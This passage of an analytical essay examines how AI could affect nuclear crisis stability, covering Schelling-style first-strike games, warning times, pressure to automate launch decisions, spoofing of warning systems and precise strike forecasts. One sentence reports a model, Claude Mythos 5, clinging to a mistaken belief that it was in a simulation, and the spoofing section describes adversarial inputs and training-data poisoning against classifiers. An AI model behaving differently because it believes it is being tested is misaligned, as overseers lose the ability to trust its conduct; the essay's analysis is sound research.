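This fraction can be read as the chance that a state will be struck first by another, if war is certain and each state is equally likely to start it. That chance is two-thirds with three states and eight-ninths with nine, the number of countries that now have nuclear weapons. So a threshold of 0.8 would guarantee stability among four powers but not among nine. States that fail the test may still avoid war, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

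These results depend on how the game is set up. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two enriched versions of an escalation model and found that the solution could change from no pre-emptive strike to a pre-emptive strike, depending on the game's structure and the values of the outcomes. A proof that one game is stable is therefore weak evidence about a real rivalry whose rules nobody has specified.

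States may also have a reason to keep their rivals somewhat afraid. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, models superpowers that plan attacks on each other's weapons without expecting to carry them out confidently. Each wants its rival to believe it might launch such an attack as a last resort. In Schelling's game, each would try to keep its rival's estimate of the danger above zero but below 1 − h, possibly without knowing the rival's h.

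## Does machine speed leave more or less time to avoid a mistake?

Schelling's players choose between attacking and waiting, and in his basic game how long they take doesn't matter. In a real crisis, a country that wants to retaliate before its forces are hit has to decide while the missiles are in the air. Whether machine speed helps depends on how long a decision takes and how much time there is to make it, and AI could shorten both.

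### Minutes of warning

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. One fired from a submarine near the target's coast may take ten to fifteen minutes. Leaders have less time to decide, because officers must first assess the warning, and an order to retaliate takes time to reach the crews. In 1980, Odom thought NORAD's warnings gave a president five to ten minutes, and Yeltsin reportedly had ten in 1995.

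If a country wants to fire before the missiles land, the time left for its leaders is

A = F − w − e

where F is the flight time, w is the time needed to detect and assess the launch, and e is the time needed to send and carry out the order. Suppose that F is 30 minutes, w is 6 and e is 5. Leaders then have 19 minutes. If AI cuts w to 1 minute, they have 24. Against a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, the same improvement gives them 6 minutes instead of 1, so faster warning helps most when time is shortest.

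Horowitz argues that extra minutes might also improve the decision. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slower, more deliberate thinking (System 2). People under time pressure rely more on System 1. According to Agahi, software could save time by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

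The gain can vanish if the rival gets faster too. In the example, if the rival replaced its 30-minute missiles with 12-minute ones, leaders would have 6 minutes even with the warning system improved by AI. They had 19 minutes before either change. AI can also speed up the attacker's planning. Agahi notes that AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran.

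If a machine makes the decision itself, its thinking speed also matters. A machine that reasoned 1,000 times as fast as a person could do about a week's worth of human thinking in ten minutes. If attacks also became 1,000 times faster, it could do only ten minutes' worth. Missiles can't physically speed up that much, but a cyberattack on a command system might take effect in seconds, so faster reasoning would add more thinking time for a missile warning than for a cyberattack.

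However, more thinking does not produce more evidence. In October 1979, the Pentagon duty officer needed to see whether a second radar would confirm the track, and in 1995 the Russians had to watch the Norwegian rocket until they could see where it was heading. A superintelligence would have had to wait for the same radar returns, although it might have used the time to search government records for the notice Norway had sent.

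### Why rivals might automate

The pessimistic argument begins with each side's fear of being slower. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, used "machine speed" to describe an ability that would let a military act before its opponent could respond. Horowitz explains that states facing such an opponent may fear losing a conventional war, or their own leaders, before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They could respond by removing the slowest part of the decision process, usually a person.

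Suppose that in a crisis Red puts the chance of an attack by Blue at 1 per cent (all the probabilities here are invented). If Red waits for a human to approve retaliation, an attack would have a 40 per cent chance of destroying its ability to retaliate before approval comes. An automated system would avoid that danger but has a 0.5 per cent chance of launching by mistake. If Red considers the two outcomes equally bad, it keeps the human, because doing so carries a risk of 0.4 per cent (0.01 × 0.4) rather than 0.5 per cent.

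Now suppose Blue automates and has the same 0.5 per cent chance of launching by mistake. Red's estimate of the chance of attack rises to about 1.5 per cent, and the risk of keeping the human rises to 0.6 per cent, so Red automates too. As with Schelling's warning rules, each side's precaution gives the other a reason to take a more dangerous one.

The result depends heavily on how well Red's forces can survive. If waiting for a human had a 5 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, the risk would be 0.05 per cent before Blue automated and 0.075 per cent afterwards, so Red would keep the human either way. If the chance were 80 per cent, Red would automate whether or not Blue did.

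This fits Horowitz's view that countries that doubt their second-strike forces are more tempted to automate. He thinks North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. But confidence in retaliation cannot be the only influence, because Russia has a very large arsenal and has still shown interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo whose status is disputed. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

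The type of government might also matter. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz suggests that they might use algorithms to reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order. He thinks they might be reluctant at first to hand power to a machine, but that distrust of their own people could lead them to rely on AI more and more.

Militaries also have strong reasons not to automate. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Developers would have to train warning software largely on simulated nuclear attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. Horowitz adds that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, though this is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. He expects the greatest danger early, when enthusiasm for a system exceeds its reliability. Later,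 after accidents, officers may trust it too little and lose the extra minutes it could have given them.

American practice so far looks cautious. Scharre and Depp (2026) found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI a low priority, although some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Pentagon was mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is weak evidence against the pressure to automate, because the United States has some of the world's most survivable nuclear forces and, if Horowitz is right, should be among the last countries to feel that pressure.

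### The flash crash

Pessimists often compare automated forces to automated traders. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. That September the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, jointly reported that a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading algorithms bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster still.

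In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic circuit breaker then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Economists still dispute how much of the fall the one program caused.

The crash is good evidence that automated systems built by different organisations can interact in ways none of their builders planned, before people understand what is happening. Military systems could form a similar loop. Red's software might move missiles out of their garrisons because Blue's aircraft changed course, and Blue's software might treat the movement as preparation for an attack.

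The crash is an imperfect model of nuclear war, though. Trading algorithms are designed to act constantly, while nuclear forces almost never fire. A feedback loop is therefore more likely to develop among alerts, jamming, cyberattacks and conventional strikes, and would reach nuclear weapons only if someone had connected them to it. Caution also made the 2010 crash worse, because prices fell further when some traders withdrew and left fewer buyers. A military system that stopped acting when its information was unclear would usually give its rival less to react to, unless the rival mistook its inactivity for something worse.

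The comparison is also too optimistic because no institution can pause two nuclear rivals at the same moment or undo a nuclear explosion. The exchange stood between buyers and sellers and could stop them all at once. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual securities at absurd prices.

Each country could build its own automated "firebreak" to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, and Arms Control Today proposes technical talks on these. But Red's firebreak would not stop Blue, and if Red's forces were vulnerable, Blue could gain by attacking during the pause. A country that expected this might remove its firebreak in a crisis, when the firebreak would be most useful.

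### More turns, more chances of error

Schelling analyzed a game that helps to show when speed itself is dangerous. Red and Blue take turns, and on each turn a player can attack or wait. There is also a probability p on each turn that the player attacks for no good reason.

To find the rational strategy, start at the last turn and work backwards. The player who moves last has no later attack to fear, so it waits. A player at an earlier turn has to consider the chance that its rival will attack for no good reason at any of its remaining turns. If the rival has n turns left and the errors are independent, that chance is

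1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack is worth h. As in the simpler game, a player prefers to wait if the total is below 1 − h and to attack if it is higher. When it is higher, the other player can foresee the attack, so whoever has the first turn attacks at once.

With h at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. If p is 0.001, the total passes the limit when the rival has 693 turns. How long that takes depends on the pace:

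| Pace of the rival's turns | Time taken by 693 turns |
|---|---|
| One a day | Nearly two years |
| One an hour | 29 days |
| One a minute | Under 12 hours |
| One a second | Under 12 minutes |
| 1,000 a second | 0.7 seconds |

If perfectly rational players knew at the start that the crisis would last beyond the 693rd turn, the first player would attack immediately. At one turn a second, a day-long crisis would stay below the limit only if the chance of error at each turn were less than about 1 in 125,000. A machine that acted more often than a person would therefore need a proportionally lower chance of error at each turn.

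Schelling also considered a version in which the total risk is fixed at P. Dividing the same crisis into more turns then makes each turn safer, with a chance of error of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The number of turns no longer matters. If P were the same for both, twelve minutes of machine decisions would be just as dangerous as twelve minutes with a single human decision.

Independent errors fit the first version. A random hardware fault, for example, might have a fresh chance of occurring every second. Errors with a common cause are closer to the second. Warning software that mistakes sunlight on clouds for a missile will probably make the same mistake if it examines the image again a second later. In the 2026 incident at Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos 5 also held to its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation rather than reassessing it at each step.

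Suppose tests show an average error rate of 1 in 1,000. If this is the chance of a random fault at every turn, the risk of a mistaken attack reaches 50 per cent after 693 turns. If it is the chance that the software contains a flaw that will cause an attack in this crisis, the risk is still 0.1 per cent. The real case probably lies between these. If the 693 turns included only 20 situations that differed enough to test the software separately, the risk would be about 2 per cent. The number of new situations matters more than the number of calculations, though two fast systems reacting to each other might create new situations quickly.

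Correlated errors are not necessarily safer than independent ones, because the fixed risk could be large and repeated checks by the same software would not reveal it. Speed can also make a hidden flaw more dangerous by leaving no time to repair it. If a system made one decision a day, engineers might notice an odd but harmless response and correct the fault before the next decision, but at one a second, the crisis might be over before anyone had read the first log.

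### When there is no need to hurry

The optimistic argument is that a country with survivable forces can stay out of the race for speed. If its submarines could retaliate hours or days after an attack, the equation for decision time would no longer apply, because leaders would not have to fire before the missiles landed. They could wait for confirmed explosions, as the Soviet General Staff normally planned to do and as Odom wanted American presidents to be able to do. A rival would then gain little advantage from faster computers.

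A country in this position could even build in a delay. Suppose that 2 per cent of serious alarms would cause a mistaken launch if leaders had to decide within ten minutes, and that leaders would discover nine in ten of those errors within an hour. A one-hour delay would cut the rate of mistaken launches to 0.2 per cent. The delay would have little downside if enough weapons, and enough of the command system, could survive for that hour.

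The command system is often harder to protect than the weapons. Submarines may survive an attack that kills the people who control them. Even a perfectly rational government that expects to be killed in the first few minutes has a reason to decide quickly or to delegate authority in advance. A superintelligence with copies of itself in many places might be harder to destroy than a government in one capital, but the copies would still need to be able to communicate with the weapons.

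Speed can also help rivals clear up an accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the superpowers set up a hotline the following year. Automated systems could exchange technical data within seconds of an unplanned launch or a drone straying across a border. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he thinks mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He cautions that it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident, and expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

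At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. If officials had to argue during an emergency about whether to use the channel, they could lose the time it was meant to save.

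### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear powers have promised not to let machines make the final decision. The 2022 US nuclear policy review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, Britain, China, France and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp call the joint US–Chinese statement of November 2024 a valuable first step, but only modest progress.

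An attempt to extend the promise to more countries failed at the 2026 conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for human control over nuclear command initially had unusually broad support. According to InDepthNews, Russia alone opposed the wording in earlier drafts, and negotiators later dropped it. Even the weakened text did not become a commitment, because the conference, like the two before it, ended without an agreed final document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*).

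In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". This would cover conventional attacks, which could put pressure on nuclear forces. But the account comes only from the US side, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

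The principle has wide support. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) judges that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He still wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts might escalate. Such uses may be hard to keep separate from launch decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, because the US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other military networks feed or could feed information into them. A person might make every launch decision and still depend on software at each earlier stage.

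None of these promises guarantees that the person will have enough time. A president who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is in the loop, but has no time to question it. Arms Control Today argues that human control is necessary but not sufficient, and that nuclear powers should also abandon plans for prompt retaliation. The promises would also be hard to verify, because outsiders can't directly observe how much autonomy a system has. A government that doubted its rival's promise might keep an automated system ready in case the rival had done the same.

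## Can one side deceive the other's warning system?

Extra time helps a decision-maker only if the evidence it receives is genuine. A rival could mislead even a perfect reasoner by spoofing, which means deliberately feeding false signals to its sensors or analysts. Unlike a faulty chip or a sunlit cloud, which causes a false alarm at random, a spoofer can time one to do the most harm.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that any method of combining sensor data relies on assumptions, and that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI. Suppose a warning system is designed on the assumption that nobody can tamper with two satellites at once. If a hacker tampers with both, the system will treat the two forged reports as strong confirmation of each other, even though its reasoning is valid.

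### What a deceiver might try

A country could simulate an attack, so that its rival sees missiles that do not exist. It could hide a real attack, so that the rival sees nothing until it is too late to respond. Or it could make the rival distrust its own sensors and doubt even a true alarm.

In general terms, a deceiver has four kinds of tool:

- False signals imitate the heat, radar echo or radio traffic of real weapons.
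- Some inputs exploit weaknesses in a classifier, which is software that sorts images or signals into categories. He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, draws on more than a decade of research into such attacks, including work on satellite and aerial images.
- Corrupted training data teaches software to make a mistake before anyone uses it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, treats this as a national security risk.
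- Forged communications include fake orders, recordings and videos. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, notes that these have become both easier to make and harder to tell from genuine ones.

US Army doctrine quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* (2019) recommends using confusing signals to deceive indecisive commanders who avoid risk. Bold commanders are easier to fool by confirming what they already believe, which leaves them "especially certain and very wrong".

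A deceiver could exploit a perfect reasoner's expectations, even though the reasoner would not cling to a belief out of pride. A deceiver could also deprive it of useful evidence. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of Edward Geist's 2023 book of that name, describes his idea of "engineered multistability", in which a country makes every sensor reading fit several explanations. If a reading is equally likely in peace and before an attack, then by Bayes' rule it does not change the probability of attack.

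### Evidence from exercises and experiments

There seems to be no publicly known case of a country spoofing a nuclear warning system into reporting a missile attack. The closest evidence comes from conventional battles.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert. The Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real guns. Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them, and lost more than half of its firing units. The exercise shows that decoys can fool people and software working together, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed to the error. Chinese military writers recommend attacking a rival's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. They also want their own officers to practise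 overruling bad advice from AI.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, ran a more controlled test. They gave nine language models 136 battlefield scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops. They then degraded the information in two ways:

| Information given to the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Score |
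|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 40 per cent missing | 0.74 |
| 40 per cent replaced by conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources | 0.48 |

False reports did much more damage than gaps. The models tended to pick one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction, instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious.

A perfect reasoner would not make that mistake, but it would probably score lower too, because the false reports replaced true ones that it could not always reconstruct. The drop in score therefore reflects both bad reasoning and missing evidence. The scenarios were ground battles, not nuclear warnings, and the models date from early 2026. The experiment is good evidence that those models handled deception badly, but only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would handle it.

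### How spoofing changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose that on a tense day Red puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 10,000. Its warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. If the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will spoof an alarm that day. The probability falls to

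0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.09

The sensors are as accurate as before, but a forged alarm is now ten times as likely as a real one. What Red should do depends on its critical risk, the probability of attack above which it prefers to strike first:

| Chance of a spoofed alarm | Probability that an alarm is real | Red with survivable forces (critical risk 0.8) | Red with exposed forces (critical risk 0.05) |
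|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | Strikes | Strikes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | Waits | Strikes |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | Waits | Waits |

If Red's forces can survive an attack, knowing about spoofing makes Red safer, because it waits when it would otherwise have struck. But if its forces are vulnerable, Red may rationally start a nuclear war over an alarm that is 91 per cent likely to be false.

The calculation also assumes that Red knows how likely spoofing is. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 but Red has never considered the possibility, it will be 99 per cent sure of an attack when it should be 9 per cent sure. A perfect reasoner would allow for methods of deception that it had not thought of, but it would have little evidence about how common they are.

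The bottom row of the table shows why a rival might want to discredit Red's sensors. After enough forged alarms, even a nervous Red would ignore a real one. Red could still retaliate after the attack if its forces survived, so this deception is most useful against a country that depends on launch on warning.

A fake attack would also be more believable during a crisis. If a severe crisis had already raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100, an alarm would be 91 per cent likely to be real, even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoofing. Someone trying to deceive Red would therefore wait for a crisis. If Red anticipated this and raised its estimate of spoofing to 1 in 100 as well, the chance that the alarm was real would be 50 per cent, which is still far too high for a country with exposed forces to wait.

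Hiding attacks would make silence from Red's warning system less reassuring, though silence still could not raise Red's estimate of the chance that an attack was under way. In the same crisis, silence from a system that detects 99 per cent of attacks would lower that estimate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If Blue could hide half of its attacks, silence would lower it only to about 1 in 200.

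### Who would want to?

A rational Blue would rarely want Red to think that Blue was attacking. If Red's forces were vulnerable, Red might respond with a nuclear strike. If they were well protected, a fake attack would be less dangerous to Blue but would also achieve less. The gains Blue might still hope for are small relative to the risk. It might wear out Red's crews, or see where Red's mobile missiles went when they left their bases, much as the decoys in the Gobi exercise exposed Blue's guns.

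Hiding a real attack could be worth much more. In Schelling's model of imperfect warning, peace is worth 1. If a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9, cutting the victim's chance of detecting an attack from 90 to 50 per cent would raise the value of attacking a waiting country from 0.09 to 0.45. Peace would still be better, but an attacker that already feared war would have more reason to strike first.

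A third party might want to start a war between two others. Cold War strategists called such a war catalytic, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction and is unchanged by it. They worried mainly that a small or new nuclear power would start one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson (2021) argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made catalytic war more plausible, because a group could try to start one without acquiring a nuclear weapon.

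The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a 2016 incident in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The incident shows that a crude fake can provoke a minister into a public threat, but military warning systems were not involved, so it does not show that a fake could get past them.

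The essay's other scenarios are fictional. In one, hackers attack two rival states and make each blame the other. In another, a forged video shows one country's commanders planning a first strike, and its rival's AI-assisted intelligence system accepts it as genuine. Johnson acknowledges that such plots might fail, for instance if software exposed the forgery or the accused government reassured its rival.

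Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models let people with little expertise produce false material in enormous quantities, so many more groups could attempt this kind of deception. He illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The increase in false material is well established, but whether it would lead a nuclear-armed government to attack is debatable.

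Two perfectly rational rivals would have some protection against a third party trying to fake an attack by one of them. If each knew that the other had little to gain from attacking, it would treat an unexplained alarm as probably fake. This protection would be weakest in a crisis, when each had more reason to suspect the other.

### Can detection keep up with deception?

AI could improve warning systems as well as deception. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimistic case that software that quickly processes large amounts of data might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

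Geist doubts that more data will solve the problem, for two reasons that Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. First, to make sense of unreliable data, an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and any data used to support that theory might be unreliable too. Second, the computing needed to combine the data can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin adds that this limit applies to the hardest cases, and that approximate answers may be good enough in many others. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, but it would still have to decide which sources to trust.

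The side that is hiding also knows its own forces better than its rival does. It can test its decoys against a simulation of those forces, while the rival has to guess what the real ones look like. This advantage is probably larger for hiding a submarine than for faking a missile attack. A rocket launch is bright enough for satellites to see, and the missile then follows a predictable path, so a convincing fake would have to produce matching signals on several sensors at the right times. But Geist and Blumenthal note that methods for detecting fakes need genuine examples for comparison, and nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack.

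Better deception might make deterrence more stable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", which would make a disarming first strike less reliable. But Geist and Blumenthal also expected a "more jittery world", because countries that know they are missing something feel insecure. A country whose forces can survive a first strike gains from better decoys and loses little when warning becomes less reliable, but one that has to fire before the missiles land may be more frightened by doubtful warnings than reassured by its decoys.

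Militaries are likely to invest in deception either way. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, recommends that American forces use AI for deception. The report is a preliminary assessment and does not present results from the field.

### Independent sensors and shared data

The US military requires two different kinds of sensor, mainly infrared satellites and radars, to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* calls this dual phenomenology. Suppose that Red adds a second sensor that also detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that someone who has fooled the first has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the second. In the earlier example with a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoofing, an alarm from both sensors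 would be 91 per cent likely to be real, compared with 9 per cent when Red had only one sensor. If only one of the two sensors raised an alarm, it would be about 0.1 per cent likely to be real.

This works only if the sensors are independent under deliberate interference as well as random faults. If a single break-in let the spoofer forge both readings half the time, two alarms would mean only a 16 per cent chance of attack. Requiring two alarms also gives a real attacker a reason to blind one sensor. If Blue could do that half the time, an alarm from the other sensor alone would still mean a nearly 5 per cent chance of attack, close to the level at which Red would strike if its forces were exposed.

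AI may weaken this safeguard by combining the readings too early. Richter and Tom found that Chinese researchers were using machine learning to merge data from several sensors into one verdict. Merging reduces random noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails, but it can make it hard to tell which sensor raised the alarm. A forged signal could then contribute to a confident verdict without anyone noticing that the other sensors disagreed. Using separate software for each type of sensor would keep their readings available for comparison. Richter and Tom infer China's approach from technical papers and official writings, and acknowledge that outsiders cannot be confident about its rules for nuclear use.

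Wilde prefers institutional safeguards against forged messages to digital ones. For example, an officer who receives an order by video could call back on a separate line to confirm it, however convincing the video looks. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might also agree to involve humans in early warning. Those people would still need a source of information that the spoofer had not compromised.

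Rivals could also share warning data, which would be especially useful against deception by a third party, since neither rival would want the war. Red would learn very little from a simple denial by Blue, because a real attacker would also deny attacking. But suppose Red had its own instruments at Blue's missile bases, and an attacker could fake their readings only one time in ten. If the instruments showed that Blue's missiles were still in their silos, the probability of a real attack would fall from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. Blue would have to accept a rival's equipment at its most sensitive sites, however, and Geist and Blumenthal warn that each side might suspect the other of staging what it was allowed to see. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging early-warning data, but it never began work.

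## Would precise forecasts of a first strike make one more likely?

Unreliable sensors are a problem for an attacker as well as a defender. To disarm a rival, a country has to know where the rival's weapons are, whether its own weapons will work, and how the rival will respond. It can't rehearse the whole attack, so many strategists think no sane leader would trust a plan for one, and that doubt about the outcome helps keep the peace. A superintelligence that could forecast the outcome accurately might remove that doubt.

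### Why small failure rates matter

Suppose Red has to destroy 300 of Blue's missiles, and a single survivor could do unacceptable damage. If Red destroys each missile with probability k, and the failures are independent, it destroys all of them with probability k³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each target | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | Practically zero |
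| 0.99 | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 74 per cent |
| 0.99997 | 0.01 | 99 per cent |

Red's plan therefore depends on whether it fails once in 100 attempts or once in 1,000, and Red can barely distinguish the two by testing. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) reports that the United States typically fired only 25 to 30 test missiles when it first deployed a new type, and five to ten a year after that. A weapon that fails once in 100 attempts would still pass 30 tests in a row 74 per cent of the time, so a perfect record would not show that its failure rate was any lower. To be 95 per cent confident of a failure rate below one in 1,000, Red would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. At the paper's price of more than $10 million a missile, those tests would cost over $30 billion.

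### Errors that every weapon shares

Even 3,000 tests would not reveal an error that occurs only on the way to the real target. Bunn and Tsipis distinguished errors that vary randomly between missiles from those that affect many missiles in the same way. Random errors average out in a large attack, as 2,000 rolls of a die do. But if Red's maps place one silo 20 metres south of its true position, they probably misplace the neighbouring silos too. Winds over the target area and mistakes in Red's model of the earth's gravity can also push many warheads in the same direction. Shared errors like these do not average out, however many warheads Red launches.

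Bunn and Tsipis analysed a hypothetical Soviet attack on the 1,000 American silos that held Minuteman missiles. American planners had begun to fear such an attack as the Soviet Union developed missiles with several warheads each, and their fears grew in 1977, when it began testing a much more accurate guidance system. A Soviet warhead that worked had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two had an 86 per cent chance. If a quarter of the missiles failed, the figure for two warheads fell to 72 per cent. Bunn and Tsipis then worked out what moderate bad luck would do:

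| What goes worse than planned | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 per cent |
| Warheads are 10 per cent less accurate | 66 per cent |
| Missiles are 10 per cent less reliable | 67 per cent |
| Explosions are 25 per cent weaker | 66 per cent |
| Silos are 20 per cent stronger | 68 per cent |
| Dust and wind from the first explosions disrupt the second wave | 65 per cent |
| All of these factors are unfavourable | 45 per cent |

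If each silo's fate were independent of the others, an attack with a 72 per cent success rate would almost always destroy between 690 and 750 silos. Shared errors could reduce the number destroyed to 450. If the warheads also landed about 280 metres off target on average, the number would fall to 310.

The Soviet Union could not rule out such errors. It tested most of its missiles on flights of 6,500 kilometres, but many wartime flights would have been nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. The first three tests of one American warhead released much less energy than its designers had predicted. The attack would also have needed several hundred people to act on time in circumstances none of them had experienced. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the silos, and that its planner would have to consider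 the "worst plausible outcome" as well as the expected one.

These figures describe the missiles of 1983, and Bunn and Tsipis expected them to become outdated. If Soviet warheads became twice as accurate, two per silo would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even with some bad luck, because the extra accuracy would leave room for error. They also warned that greater confidence in predictions, combined with weapons that killed fewer civilians, would increase the temptation to strike. They recommended strict limits on missile tests. Such limits would do less to preserve doubt about a strike's outcome if an AI system could learn from simulations what engineers now learn from test flights.

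### What a precise forecast does

In the example with 300 targets, suppose Red does not know how strong Blue's silos are. Red destroys each silo with probability 0.999 if they are weak and 0.9 if they are strong. Red considers the two equally likely, so its chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent (half of 74 per cent, plus half of almost zero). Red then builds a model that correctly determines whether the silos are weak or strong.

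| Chance of success that Red requires | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | Never strikes | Strikes half the time |
| 30 per cent | Always strikes | Strikes half the time |

The model makes a cautious Red more dangerous and a reckless Red less so. Before Red runs it, the average of the forecasts it might produce has to equal Red's existing estimate:

0.5 × 74 per cent + 0.5 × 0 per cent = 37 per cent

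With any good forecast, better information spreads out the estimates of how a first strike would go but does not shift their average. Its effect on the likelihood of a strike therefore depends on whether Red was already willing to strike.

The chance of success Red would need before striking depends partly on how much it fears an attack by Blue. Suppose that Red would gain 10 units from a successful strike and lose 1,000 if any of Blue's missiles survived. In quiet times it would need a 99 per cent chance of success, so even the favourable forecast of 74 per cent would not be enough. But if Red saw a 30 per cent chance that Blue was about to attack, and would lose 1,000 in that attack too, it would lose 300 on average by waiting. Red would then strike if its chance of success were above 69 per cent. If it saw a 70 per cent chance of an attack by Blue, it would need only a 30 per cent chance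 of success. With these numbers, the model makes war more likely in a serious crisis and less likely in a desperate one.

No nuclear power has yet tried to disarm another, which suggests that their leaders normally find the odds too poor. In quiet times, better forecasts can't reduce the likelihood of a strike by such leaders and might increase it. But they can restrain a government that would otherwise attack because of a hopeful guess.

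A less accurate model might be safer. If it is right nine times in ten, a favourable forecast means a 67 per cent chance of success (0.9 × 74), so a cautious Red that requires 70 per cent still waits. An unfavourable forecast means a 7 per cent chance, so a reckless Red that requires 30 per cent now waits. The model must be right at least about 95 per cent of the time before a favourable forecast leads the cautious Red to strike, but only about 60 per cent of the time for an unfavourable one to stop the reckless Red.

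A precise forecast can also encourage a strike when it is no more favourable than Red expected. Suppose Red thinks five of Blue's warheads would get through if it struck, but sees a 25 per cent chance of none and a 25 per cent chance of ten. Red is cautious, so it measures its loss as the square of the number of warheads that hit it. Its expected loss from striking is 37.5 (0.5 × 25 + 0.25 × 100). If its expected loss from waiting is 30, it waits. If Red then learns from a model that exactly five would get through, its loss from striking falls to 25 and it strikes, even though its original estimate has only been confirmed.

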